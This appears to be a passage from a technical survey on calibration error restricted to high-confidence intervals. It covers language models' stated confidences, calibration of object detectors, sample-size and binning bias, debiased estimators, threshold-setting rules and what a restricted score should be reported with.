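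Models often state the same few confidence values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that models using a scale from 0 to 100 gave only 15 to 28 different values, and that each model's three most common values made up more than 78% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68.4% of cases and was right in 79% of those. If 100 has its own bin, this value adds $0.684\times0.21\approx0.14$ to the model's ECE. The remaining answers would need an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.45 to add as much. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95 and was right in 85% of those cases.

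Two Llama 4 models gave a confidence of exactly 90 more often than any other number, in 35.6% and 38.9% of cases. Changing the interval from "at least 0.9" to "above 0.9" would exclude more than a third of these models' answers. Evaluators who compare restricted scores need to state which end points they include, though this would hardly matter if confidences varied continuously.

Training also affects how a model's confidence is distributed. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities that models from five providers gave to the options in multiple-choice questions. Many instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, put nearly all the probability on one option. When confidence is always close to 1, the calibration gap is roughly the model's error rate, so ECE mostly reflects accuracy, and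 a score restricted to the top of the scale would be almost the same. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral showed the same pattern, but DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread their probabilities more evenly, so their restricted and whole-range scores could differ more.

The two scores can also agree while both fail to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared stated confidence with internal confidence for the model Qwen2-VL-2B. On clean images the model was 99% accurate, and both kinds of confidence were concentrated between 0.8 and 1, so restricting ECE to that interval would change almost nothing. The reliability diagrams looked the same. Yet the two kinds of confidence differed by more than 0.4 in AUC, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.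 The exact size of the difference is uncertain because there were so few errors, but neither calibration score would have shown it.

The result of a test at a cut-off can depend on how researchers obtain the model's confidence. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) screened 33 models on multiple-choice questions and treated a stated confidence of 90 or more as high. It classified this high-or-low signal as valid for 28 models, invalid for four Gemma 3 models and indeterminate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the four Gemma models had passed a similar screen in which they chose whether to keep or withdraw an answer and whether to bet on it.

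Confidence is not always high, however. Claude Opus 4.6 used the full confidence range in the ConfidenceBench tests, and two of the measures that Lin and colleagues studied never exceeded 0.44 for bug fixes. For a user with a threshold of 0.9, the ECE of those two measures comes entirely from rejected predictions.

### Calibration methods on image classifiers

In 2022, Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared several calibration scores for the same classifiers. They trained three types of neural network on six image data sets, including everyday objects, butterflies, mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures from tweets about disasters. They used six calibration methods. Label smoothing, mix-up and focal loss change how the network trains. Temperature scaling, temperature scaling with an added bias correction, and histogram binning adjust the network's outputs after training. In most experiments,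 they repeated the training five times with different random seeds.

They concluded that improvement in ordinary ECE was not a strong indicator of improvement in the other scores. On the ImageNet data set, five of the six methods reduced the ECE of the top answer, but most helped very little when the score covered the five or more most probable classes. On the butterfly pictures, all six methods reduced ordinary ECE, but some increased the calibration error for the butterfly's family. These results show that ECE can miss important errors, but the other scores cover different probabilities rather than a different interval of confidence.

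The choice of settings may also have exaggerated the disagreement. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the strength of the three training methods to minimise ordinary ECE, as long as accuracy fell by no more than 5%. Methods tuned for one score are likely to improve that score more than others.

Their test with crisis images is closer to restricted scoring. It used the low, medium and high categories described earlier and the category-tolerant distance, which ignores errors that stay within a category. The uncalibrated classifier was 82.5% accurate but had some category error. All six calibration methods reduced this error, and temperature scaling, its bias-corrected version and histogram binning did particularly well. Calibration also improved this classifier's ordinary ECE.

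Part of the improvement came because the calibrated models gave fewer high outputs and more medium ones, and no model had any error in the medium category.

In an appendix, Kirchenbauer and colleagues repeated the test with the ordinary distance, so the scores were normalised restricted calibration errors. Every model then had significant error in the medium category. The zero errors in the main test therefore came from the tolerant distance rather than from good calibration, and the main test is only indirect evidence about restricted ECE.

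The ranking reversed on the chest X-rays, where the categories were "very high confidence" of COVID-19, from 0.9 to 1, and "not very high", from 0 to 0.8. The uncalibrated classifier had a higher ordinary ECE than the calibrated ones, but it had no calibration error in either category, while all six calibration methods introduced some.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues explain that the methods moved some images out of the top category, many of them probably from patients with COVID-19. The share of positive cases among the "not very high" outputs then rose above that category's limit. If a hospital alerted a doctor only at 0.9 or higher, this change could mean fewer alerts for real cases, even though ECE improved. However, the tolerant distance may have missed calibration errors within the original classifier's categories, so the X-ray result doesn't establish that restricted ECE would also favour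 the uncalibrated model.

### Cut-offs in object detection

Research on object detection contains more direct tests, because users of detectors routinely discard detections whose confidence is below a cut-off. A detector draws boxes around the objects it finds in an image and gives each box a confidence. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) defined the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), which compares confidence with precision, the share of boxes that match a real object. Later studies commonly calculated D-ECE only for boxes with a confidence above 0.3, which makes it a normalised restricted calibration error with an interval from 0.3 to 1.

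Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, varied this cut-off for five detectors on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE of the five at a cut-off of 0.3 and the best at 0.7. The detectors and images were the same, so the change in ranking came entirely from the choice of interval.

They found a similar effect when they compared calibration methods on a single detector, D-DETR. Cal-DETR, a version trained to be better calibrated, had the lowest error only at 0.3, the cut-off that many papers used. Temperature scaling, a simpler method, did better at all the other cut-offs. A reader of those papers would have chosen Cal-DETR, even if they planned to use a cut-off of 0.5, where temperature scaling gave better-calibrated boxes.

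Choices other than the interval can also reverse a ranking. Kuzucu and colleagues also kept the cut-off at 0.3 and changed the images they used to fit isotonic regression. D-ECE is in percentage points here.

| Version of D-DETR | Images used for recalibration | D-ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | None | 12.8 |
| Cal-DETR | None | 8.7 |
| Isotonic regression | Objects365, a different data set | 14.2 |
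| Isotonic regression | COCO | 1.3 |

Isotonic regression was by far the best method when the images came from the same data set, but worse than no calibration when they came from a different one. Training also changed the ranking. On street scenes from the Cityscapes data set, Cal-DETR had a lower D-ECE than plain D-DETR with the usual training (8.4 against 13.8), but a higher one after both were trained for longer on larger images (4.0 against 2.9). A restricted score can't correct for unfair comparisons like these.

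Kuzucu and colleagues recommend scoring the boxes that users would keep, with a separate cut-off for each detector, because detectors distribute their confidence differently. They choose each cut-off with a score that combines false detections, missed objects and poorly placed boxes. This is more realistic than using 0.3 for every detector, but the score counts a missed object and a false detection equally. For a self-driving car, missing a pedestrian may be much worse than braking for a shadow. A cut-off based on how harmful each error is could differ from theirs and change the ranking again.

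Object detectors are a clear example of why the distribution of confidence matters. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (Park, Sobolewski and Azizan, 2024) studies detectors that produce hundreds of predictions per image, far more than there are objects. It shows that training tends to give one prediction per object a well-calibrated confidence and push the confidence of the duplicates close to zero, even when their boxes are accurate. Suppose 6 of 300 predictions for an image have a confidence above 0.3. An average gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy among those 6 would add only 0.002 to a calibration error over all 300.

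Removing the duplicates is therefore reasonable, but calibration error is a poor way to choose the cut-off. Park and colleagues raised the cut-off from 0 to 1 for four detectors and found that D-ECE was lowest near 1, where only a few very confident and accurate boxes remain. D-ECE doesn't count the objects that the detector no longer reports, so a developer who minimised it would discard almost every detection. This is the same problem as emptying the interval of interest.

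Park and colleagues propose an object-level calibration error that averages over the real objects instead of the predictions. For each object, it averages the class probabilities of the boxes that overlap it sufficiently and calculates a Brier score from the result. An object with no such box gets a score of 1. A high confidence cut-off misses many objects, while a low one lets in duplicates with misleadingly low confidence. The best cut-off was about 0.3 for several detectors but about 0.5 for UP-DETR, so a fixed cut-off of 0.3 would have suited some detectors better than others.

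The new score agreed well with the older ones when Park and colleagues used the same selection of predictions for all of them. They scored six detectors after matching one prediction to each real object, which is possible only when the true objects are known. The correlation between object-level error and D-ECE was 0.79 on COCO and at least 0.97 on normal and foggy street scenes. Six detectors are a small sample, but the result suggests that the selection of predictions often affects the comparison more than the formula does.

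Scores for the boxes above a cut-off also need a separate count of missed objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes earlier work in which a detector trained on one driving data set and tested on another failed mostly by missing objects at its chosen cut-off. It also reports that when Kuzucu and colleagues experimented on foggy street scenes, isotonic regression improved calibration, but fog still made the boxes less accurate. A low restricted calibration error would therefore not mean that the detector was safe to use in fog.

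### Language models with an error limit

Some studies of language models report both ECE and performance at the top of the confidence scale. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* measures that performance as coverage at a fixed risk, the share of grades that a system could accept automatically without exceeding a given error rate. The table compares two models' stated confidences on SciEntsBank, a set of 10,804 short answers to science questions.

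| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUC | Coverage at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79.1% | 0.081 | 0.162 | 0.656 | 11.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.0% | 0.117 | 0.173 | 0.602 | 19.5% |

GPT-OSS-120B does better on all the whole-range measures, but a school that can tolerate 5% errors could automate many more grades with Llama. The same pattern appears at 10% risk. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest ECE of the four large models, but its coverage of about 20% was below their average of 31%.

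This is good evidence that whole-range scores can favour the wrong model for a cautious user. It is weaker evidence for restricted calibration error, because coverage measures how well a model ranks its answers, not whether its confidence is accurate. Subtracting 0.2 from every confidence would leave coverage unchanged. The school would also need some graded answers to find the right cut-off for each model, whereas it could apply its threshold directly to calibrated confidences. The breast-cancer comparison by Flores and colleagues also reversed a ranking, but it used a score that combines calibration with discrimination.

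ECE was a better guide for choosing how to measure confidence. The paper compared stated confidence, token probability and agreement among samples on three data sets, separately for small and large models. Stated confidence had the lowest average ECE in all six comparisons and the highest coverage at 10% risk in five. The exception was the small models' grading of long chemistry answers, where coverage was 0.6% with token probability and 0.5% with stated confidence, too low for either to have been of much use.

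## How much data a narrow interval needs

A comparison between coverages of 0.5% and 0.6% uses very few grades. Restricted calibration error often has the same problem, because a narrower range contains fewer predictions. When there are few predictions, chance can produce a large gap between confidence and accuracy even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

### Gaps that arise by chance

Suppose a calibrated model gives 20 answers a confidence of 0.95. On average 19 of them will be right, but the actual number varies.

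| Right answers out of 20 | Probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 0.05 |
| 19 | 38% | 0 |
| 18 | 19% | 0.05 |
| 17 | 6% | 0.10 |
| 16 or fewer | 2% | 0.15 or more |

The expected gap is 0.036. With 200 answers it is about 0.012. For groups of that size or larger, a good approximation is

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_I}},$$

where $p$ is the confidence and $n_I$ the number of predictions in the interval. Halving the expected gap therefore takes four times as many predictions. If only 2% of a model's answers fall in the interval, an evaluator needs 10,000 test questions to get 200 answers there.

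Model A and the invented model that gave a confidence of 0.95 only 20 times both had a gap of 0.15 above 0.9. Chance can't plausibly explain A's gap, since only 160 of its 200 answers were right instead of the expected 190. The other model got 16 of 20 right, and about one in 60 calibrated models would do as badly or worse. Qwen2.5-3B's coverage-conditional ECE of 0.089 is even weaker evidence of miscalibration because it comes from only 15 answers. A calibrated model that gave 15 answers a confidence of 0.8 would have an expected gap of 0.08 by chance alone.

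For 20 answers out of 1,000, the unnormalised form shrinks the expected chance gap from 0.036 to 0.0007, but it shrinks any real gap by the same factor, so the smaller value does not make the measurement more precise.

Small calibration errors take a lot of data to detect. If answers given with 0.95 confidence are right only 93% of the time, an evaluator needs about 1,000 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the overconfidence at the usual 5% significance level. Checking the whole confidence scale takes more data. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated models whose confidences were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and needed over 10,000 predictions to detect a calibration error of 2%. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%.

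### Evidence for very high accuracy

A user with a threshold of 0.99 wants to know whether more than 99% of the accepted answers are right. If the accuracy were exactly 99%, the chance of getting $n$ answers right in a row would be $0.99^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n=299$. Showing an accuracy above 99% at the 95% confidence level therefore takes about 300 answers without an error, or about 470 with one error. Showing an accuracy above 95% takes only 59 answers without an error.

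Drug-safety specialists use the same calculation, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If none of $n$ patients has a particular side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about $3/n$.

Scores that restrict the thresholds can need less data, because they keep every prediction. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, a 2025 paper, reports that for a model predicting whether patients will deteriorate, estimating the calibration slope, which measures whether predictions are too extreme or too moderate, requires 949 patients. Estimating net benefit at a threshold of 0.1 requires only 38. The comparison depends on how precise each estimate has to be, and net benefit is harder to estimate precisely at high thresholds because each accepted error counts for more. At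 a threshold of 0.9, model A's net benefit of −0.20 has a standard error of about 0.06, even with 1,000 answers. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley recommends calculating the sample size for the particular model and setting instead of relying on rules of thumb.

### Why binned scores are too high

Dividing the interval into bins increases the effect of chance. For example, a calibrated model might give 200 answers, all with confidences close to 0.95. In a single bin, their expected gap is about 0.012. In ten bins of 20 answers, the expected gap in each bin is about 0.036, and the weighted average, ECE, is therefore also about 0.036. ECE is three times as large for the same predictions because it averages absolute gaps, so chance errors in different bins can't cancel.

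Roelofs and colleagues found this bias to be largest for perfectly calibrated models. When a bin's true gap is 0, chance can only increase the measured gap, whereas when the true gap is 0.15, chance is about as likely to reduce the measured gap as to increase it. A well-calibrated model can therefore get a worse restricted score because it makes few predictions in the interval.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026) calculate the bias for a version of ECE that squares the gaps in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*. For a calibrated model with confidences spread evenly over the scale, $K$ equal-width bins and $n$ predictions, the expected score is about $K/(6n)$. With 15 bins and 1,000 predictions, this is 0.0025, which corresponds to a typical gap of 0.05. The bias grows with the number of bins per prediction, so keeping 15 bins for a small interval, which contains fewer predictions, makes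 it much worse.

The number of bins can also change the result. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, warn that choosing this number lets an analyst "fudge results", even unintentionally. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) makes the same objection and uses a score without bins.

### Correcting the bias

The simplest correction is to give every bin the same number of predictions. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins reduced the bias of all three binned estimates they tested. Equal-count bins are also easy to use for a restricted score, as long as the evaluator selects the predictions in the interval before dividing them. But if the interval holds only 20 predictions, no way of dividing them gives reliable results.

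Debiased estimates remove the part of the score that comes from chance. Write $u_i=y_i-p_i$ for the outcome minus the confidence. A bin's squared gap is the average of all the products $u_au_b$, including the product of each prediction's error with itself. These self-products are never negative, so they cause the upward bias. The debiased estimate leaves them out. For a bin of $m$ predictions, it is

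$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{a\neq b}u_au_b.$$

For the 20 answers at 0.95 with 16 right, this gives a squared gap of 0.014, so the estimated gap falls from 0.15 to 0.12. For model A's 200 answers, it falls only to 0.147. The estimate can be calculated within any interval, as long as each bin has at least two predictions. The estimate of the squared gap can be negative, which means the observed gap is smaller than chance alone would usually produce.

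Chatterjee and Barber do without bins. Their rankECE sorts the predictions by confidence and multiplies each error by the next one in the list:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}u_{(i)}\,u_{(i+1)}.$$

Neighbours in the list have almost the same confidence and so almost the same true gap, but their chance errors are independent and average out. The result estimates the squared version of ECE. Chatterjee and Barber prove that the estimate's expected value never exceeds the true value and is only slightly below it unless the gap changes erratically along the confidence scale. That condition is necessary because ECE can't be estimated in general. They also tested four sentiment classifiers on samples of 100 to 10,000 Amazon reviews, and rankECE came closer than binned estimates to a reference value calculated from 50,000 reviews.

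An evaluator can apply rankECE to an interval by sorting only the predictions inside it, but the result is unstable when errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 200 answers at about 0.95 are wrong, as expected. rankECE is about −0.0025 if no two wrong answers are next to each other in the sorted list, but about +0.0025 if two are. The positive value corresponds to a gap of 0.05. The general guarantee is too loose to help much here, because for 200 predictions it only places the estimate within 0.22 of its expected value. The basic formula also assumes that no two confidences are equal, which is often false for language models, but Chatterjee and Barber extend it to repeated values in an appendix.

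Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *TCE*, set a minimum and maximum number of predictions per bin and report the percentage of predictions that differ significantly from the observed frequency in their bin. This makes some allowance for sample size, but in a small interval the result can change abruptly. For 20 answers at 0.95, the score is 100% if 16 are right and 0% if 17 are right. A low score may also mean only that there was too little data to find a significant difference.

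### Reversals inside one bin

Using fewer bins reduces the bias but can hide real errors. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.92 and gets 98 of them right, and gives another 100 a confidence of 0.98 and gets 92 right. With a single bin from 0.9 to 1, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the gap is 0. Separating the two groups into their own bins gives a gap of 0.06 in each, so the restricted error is also 0.06.

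Whether the reversal matters depends on the user's threshold. At 0.9, it does no harm because accepting all 200 answers is the right decision. A user with a threshold of 0.95 would reject the more accurate group and accept the less accurate one. The loss would be 12.5, compared with 6.5 for the opposite decisions. Evaluators who score a single threshold at the interval's lower limit can therefore use one bin, but an interval that covers several thresholds needs more bins.

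Some corrections for bias would miss this reversal. Roelofs and colleagues propose ECE-sweep, which uses equal-count bins and increases their number until accuracy no longer rises from each bin to the next. For realistic models, it had about 30% less bias on average than the debiased estimate, although the debiased estimate did better for perfectly calibrated ones. But in this example, accuracy falls from the first bin to the second, so ECE-sweep would go back to one bin and report an error of 0. Even without a true reversal, accuracy can rise by only about 0.1 between confidences of 0.9 and 1, so a chance dip in accuracy would probably stop the method after a few bins.

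Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues avoid choosing bins by plotting a running total of outcome minus confidence, divided by the number of all predictions. The change in this total between two points is the unnormalised error for that interval, in which overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel. The difference between the plot's highest and lowest points is the largest such error over all intervals, so it is a sample version of the Cutoff Calibration Error. In the example this difference is 0.03, because half the predictions have a gap of 0.06. But 200 predictions from a calibrated model near 0.95 would give about 0.025 by chance, so finding the reversal this way would take more data.

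### At the edge of the interval

A tiny change in one confidence can move a prediction into the interval and noticeably change the score. Suppose an interval starts at 0.9 and holds 20 answers at 0.95, 19 of them right, so the gap is 0. If a wrong answer's confidence then rises from 0.899 to 0.901, the gap becomes 0.043. If the interval had held 200 answers at 0.95, 190 of them right, the same change would have made the gap only 0.004.

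Part of this jump reflects a real loss, because a user with a threshold of 0.9 now accepts a wrong answer and loses 0.9. That loss is the same in both cases, but the normalised score changes about ten times as much in the smaller group. If the evaluator had extended the interval down to 0.8 to detect underconfidence, an answer that crossed 0.8 would change the score without changing this user's decision. When a language model repeats a few round numbers, hundreds of answers can also cross an edge at once.

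### Choosing the interval after seeing the results

An evaluator who tries many intervals will probably find one that gives a misleading result. Suppose a model's answers with about 0.95 confidence are right only 90% of the time, and the evaluator divides them into ten very narrow intervals with 20 answers each. There is a 96% chance that at least one interval has exactly 19 right answers, which would make the gap between confidence and accuracy there about 0. A developer could advertise that interval, and a critic could pick the one with the most errors.

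Searching for the largest error over all intervals raises the measured error even when a model is calibrated. The results of Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues show that, for a calibrated model with many predictions, the largest unnormalised error is on average twice the error for the whole range. Normalising the scores raises it further, because an interval that contains only one wrong answer at 0.95 has a gap of 0.95.

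Medical researchers have known about this problem for decades. In *Categorising continuous variables*, Altman (1991) objected to using patients' results to choose the cut-off that divides the patients into groups. Valid methods set the rule without examining the data, for example by specifying three groups of equal size. In *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, Altman (1998) described how cancer researchers were still trying every observed value of a tumour marker as a cut-off and reporting the one with the lowest p-value.

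For example, *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*, a 2026 brain-tumour study, searched for the cut-off in gene activity that best separated patients by survival. In one group of 104 tumours, this gave a p-value of 0.0041, which would normally count as strong evidence, but correcting for the search raised it to 0.094. In another group of patients, the best cut-off made high activity look protective instead of harmful.

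Evaluators can avoid the problem by setting the interval according to how bad each kind of error would be, before they see any results. If they want to explore the data first, they can choose the interval using one half of the test set and measure calibration within it on the other half.

### An audit of accuracy promises

The same search causes trouble when developers use test data to set a threshold. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) studied models that receive a text, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option. They compared Jev 1.13, which is available only through its vendor's interface, with several versions of the open-weight model Laya. The models had to identify the purpose of 2,000 requests in Portuguese and English, choosing from five options for each request.

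Software would accept answers above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a person. Brom and Weigang wanted the accepted answers to be at least 95% or 99% accurate. The obvious rule is to start with the lowest threshold and raise it until the observed accuracy of the accepted answers reaches the target. To test this rule, they treated the 2,000 requests as the whole population and drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 from it, with replacement. They used the rule to set a threshold on each sample, then measured the accuracy of the answers that threshold accepted across all 2,000 requests.

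Whenever the target required rejecting some answers, the obvious rule missed it in 39% to 53% of the samples. This is roughly the expected rate, because the rule stops as soon as the observed accuracy reaches the target, so the true accuracy is close to the target and about as likely to be below it as above.

Other rules include a margin of safety. The existing method *Learn then Test* starts at the highest threshold and moves down as long as a statistical test supports the target accuracy. The Beta rule calculates a lower limit for the accuracy at each threshold and chooses the lowest threshold where this limit meets the target. The table shows how often three rules missed a 99% target and how many of every 1,000 requests they let the software decide.

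| Model and language | Observed accuracy | Beta rule | Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese | 39% missed, 848 decided | 1.4% missed, 400 decided | 1.4% missed, 338 decided |
| Laya multilingual, fine-tuned, Portuguese | 41% missed, 953 decided | 2.0% missed, 879 decided | 1.9% missed, 851 decided |
| Laya English, English | 53% missed, 503 decided | 2.6% missed, 88 decided | 1.1% missed, 56 decided |

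Each rule with a safety margin missed the target in at most 3.7% of the samples, partly because it accepted nothing when the evidence was too weak, which Brom and Weigang count as meeting the target. With only 250 requests for setting the threshold, no such rule could support a 99% target for any model. The rule based on observed accuracy still chose thresholds, and 50% to 65% of them missed the target.

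A safety margin protects against sampling error but not against a change in the data. On about 3,000 new requests per language, the fine-tuned Laya model was one percentage point less accurate than before, and *Learn then Test* missed the 99% target in 30% of the samples. When Brom and Weigang set Jev's threshold on English requests, that threshold met a 95% target in only 8 of 51 other languages and regional versions, although Jev's ECE never exceeded 0.030. A model can stay calibrated and still miss such a target because, in a language where it is less confident, its answers above the same threshold can be less accurate on average.

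### Uncertainty ranges

A restricted score needs an uncertainty range, but the bootstrap, the usual way of calculating one, can fail. It draws new samples from the test data with replacement, recalculates the score for each and reports the range that contains most of the results. In *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested the bootstrap on simulated sets of 100 predictions. When the true calibration error was small, the 90% ranges contained it much less than 90% of the time. Resampling adds a second round of chance error to the first, and both push the score upwards.

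Sun and colleagues developed a method that uses a debiased estimate of the error and accounts for the fact that the error can't be negative. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap gave a range of 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests that the model is miscalibrated. The new method gave 0% to 8.3%, which is compatible with perfect calibration. The two ranges are almost equally wide, so the bootstrap range here was too high rather than too narrow. To use the method on part of the scale, an evaluator would have to recalculate its formula for calibrated models, because that formula depends on the range the confidences cover.

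If the interval is a single bin, the evaluator can more simply calculate an exact binomial range for the accuracy and subtract it from the average confidence. This gives a gap between 0.10 and 0.21 for model A, and between 0.01 and 0.39 for the model with 16 right answers out of 20. Brom and Weigang used exact ranges to check the answers to which Jev gave a rounded probability of 1.00. In Portuguese, 724 of 728 were right, which gives a range of 98.6% to 99.85%, so 728 answers were too few to show whether the accuracy was above 99%.

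### What to publish with a restricted score

A restricted error of 0.15 means little without the number of predictions used to calculate it. The table shows a fuller report for models A and B.

| Item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0.9 to 1, including 0.9 | 0.9 to 1, including 0.9 |
| Reason, set in advance | Users accept answers from 0.9 | Users accept answers from 0.9 |
| Predictions inside | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
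| Average confidence minus accuracy | +0.15 | 0 |
| 95% range for this gap | 0.10 to 0.21 | −0.03 to 0.04 |
| Whole-range ECE | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Normalised error from 0.8 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Normalised error from 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.033 |

Reporting the share of predictions inside the interval helps readers notice if a developer has moved answers out of it. The signed gap shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on average. It has no upward bias, because chance errors in both directions average out, but it can hide overconfidence in one part of the interval and underconfidence in another. An interval with several thresholds therefore also needs a binned error, reported with the number of bins.

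Results for nearby limits show whether a ranking depends on where the interval starts. B has the lower error when the interval starts at 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7, so a user whose threshold is a little below 0.9 can still rely on the comparison. When the interval starts at 0.6, A has the lower error, at 0.0375 compared with 0.05 for B.
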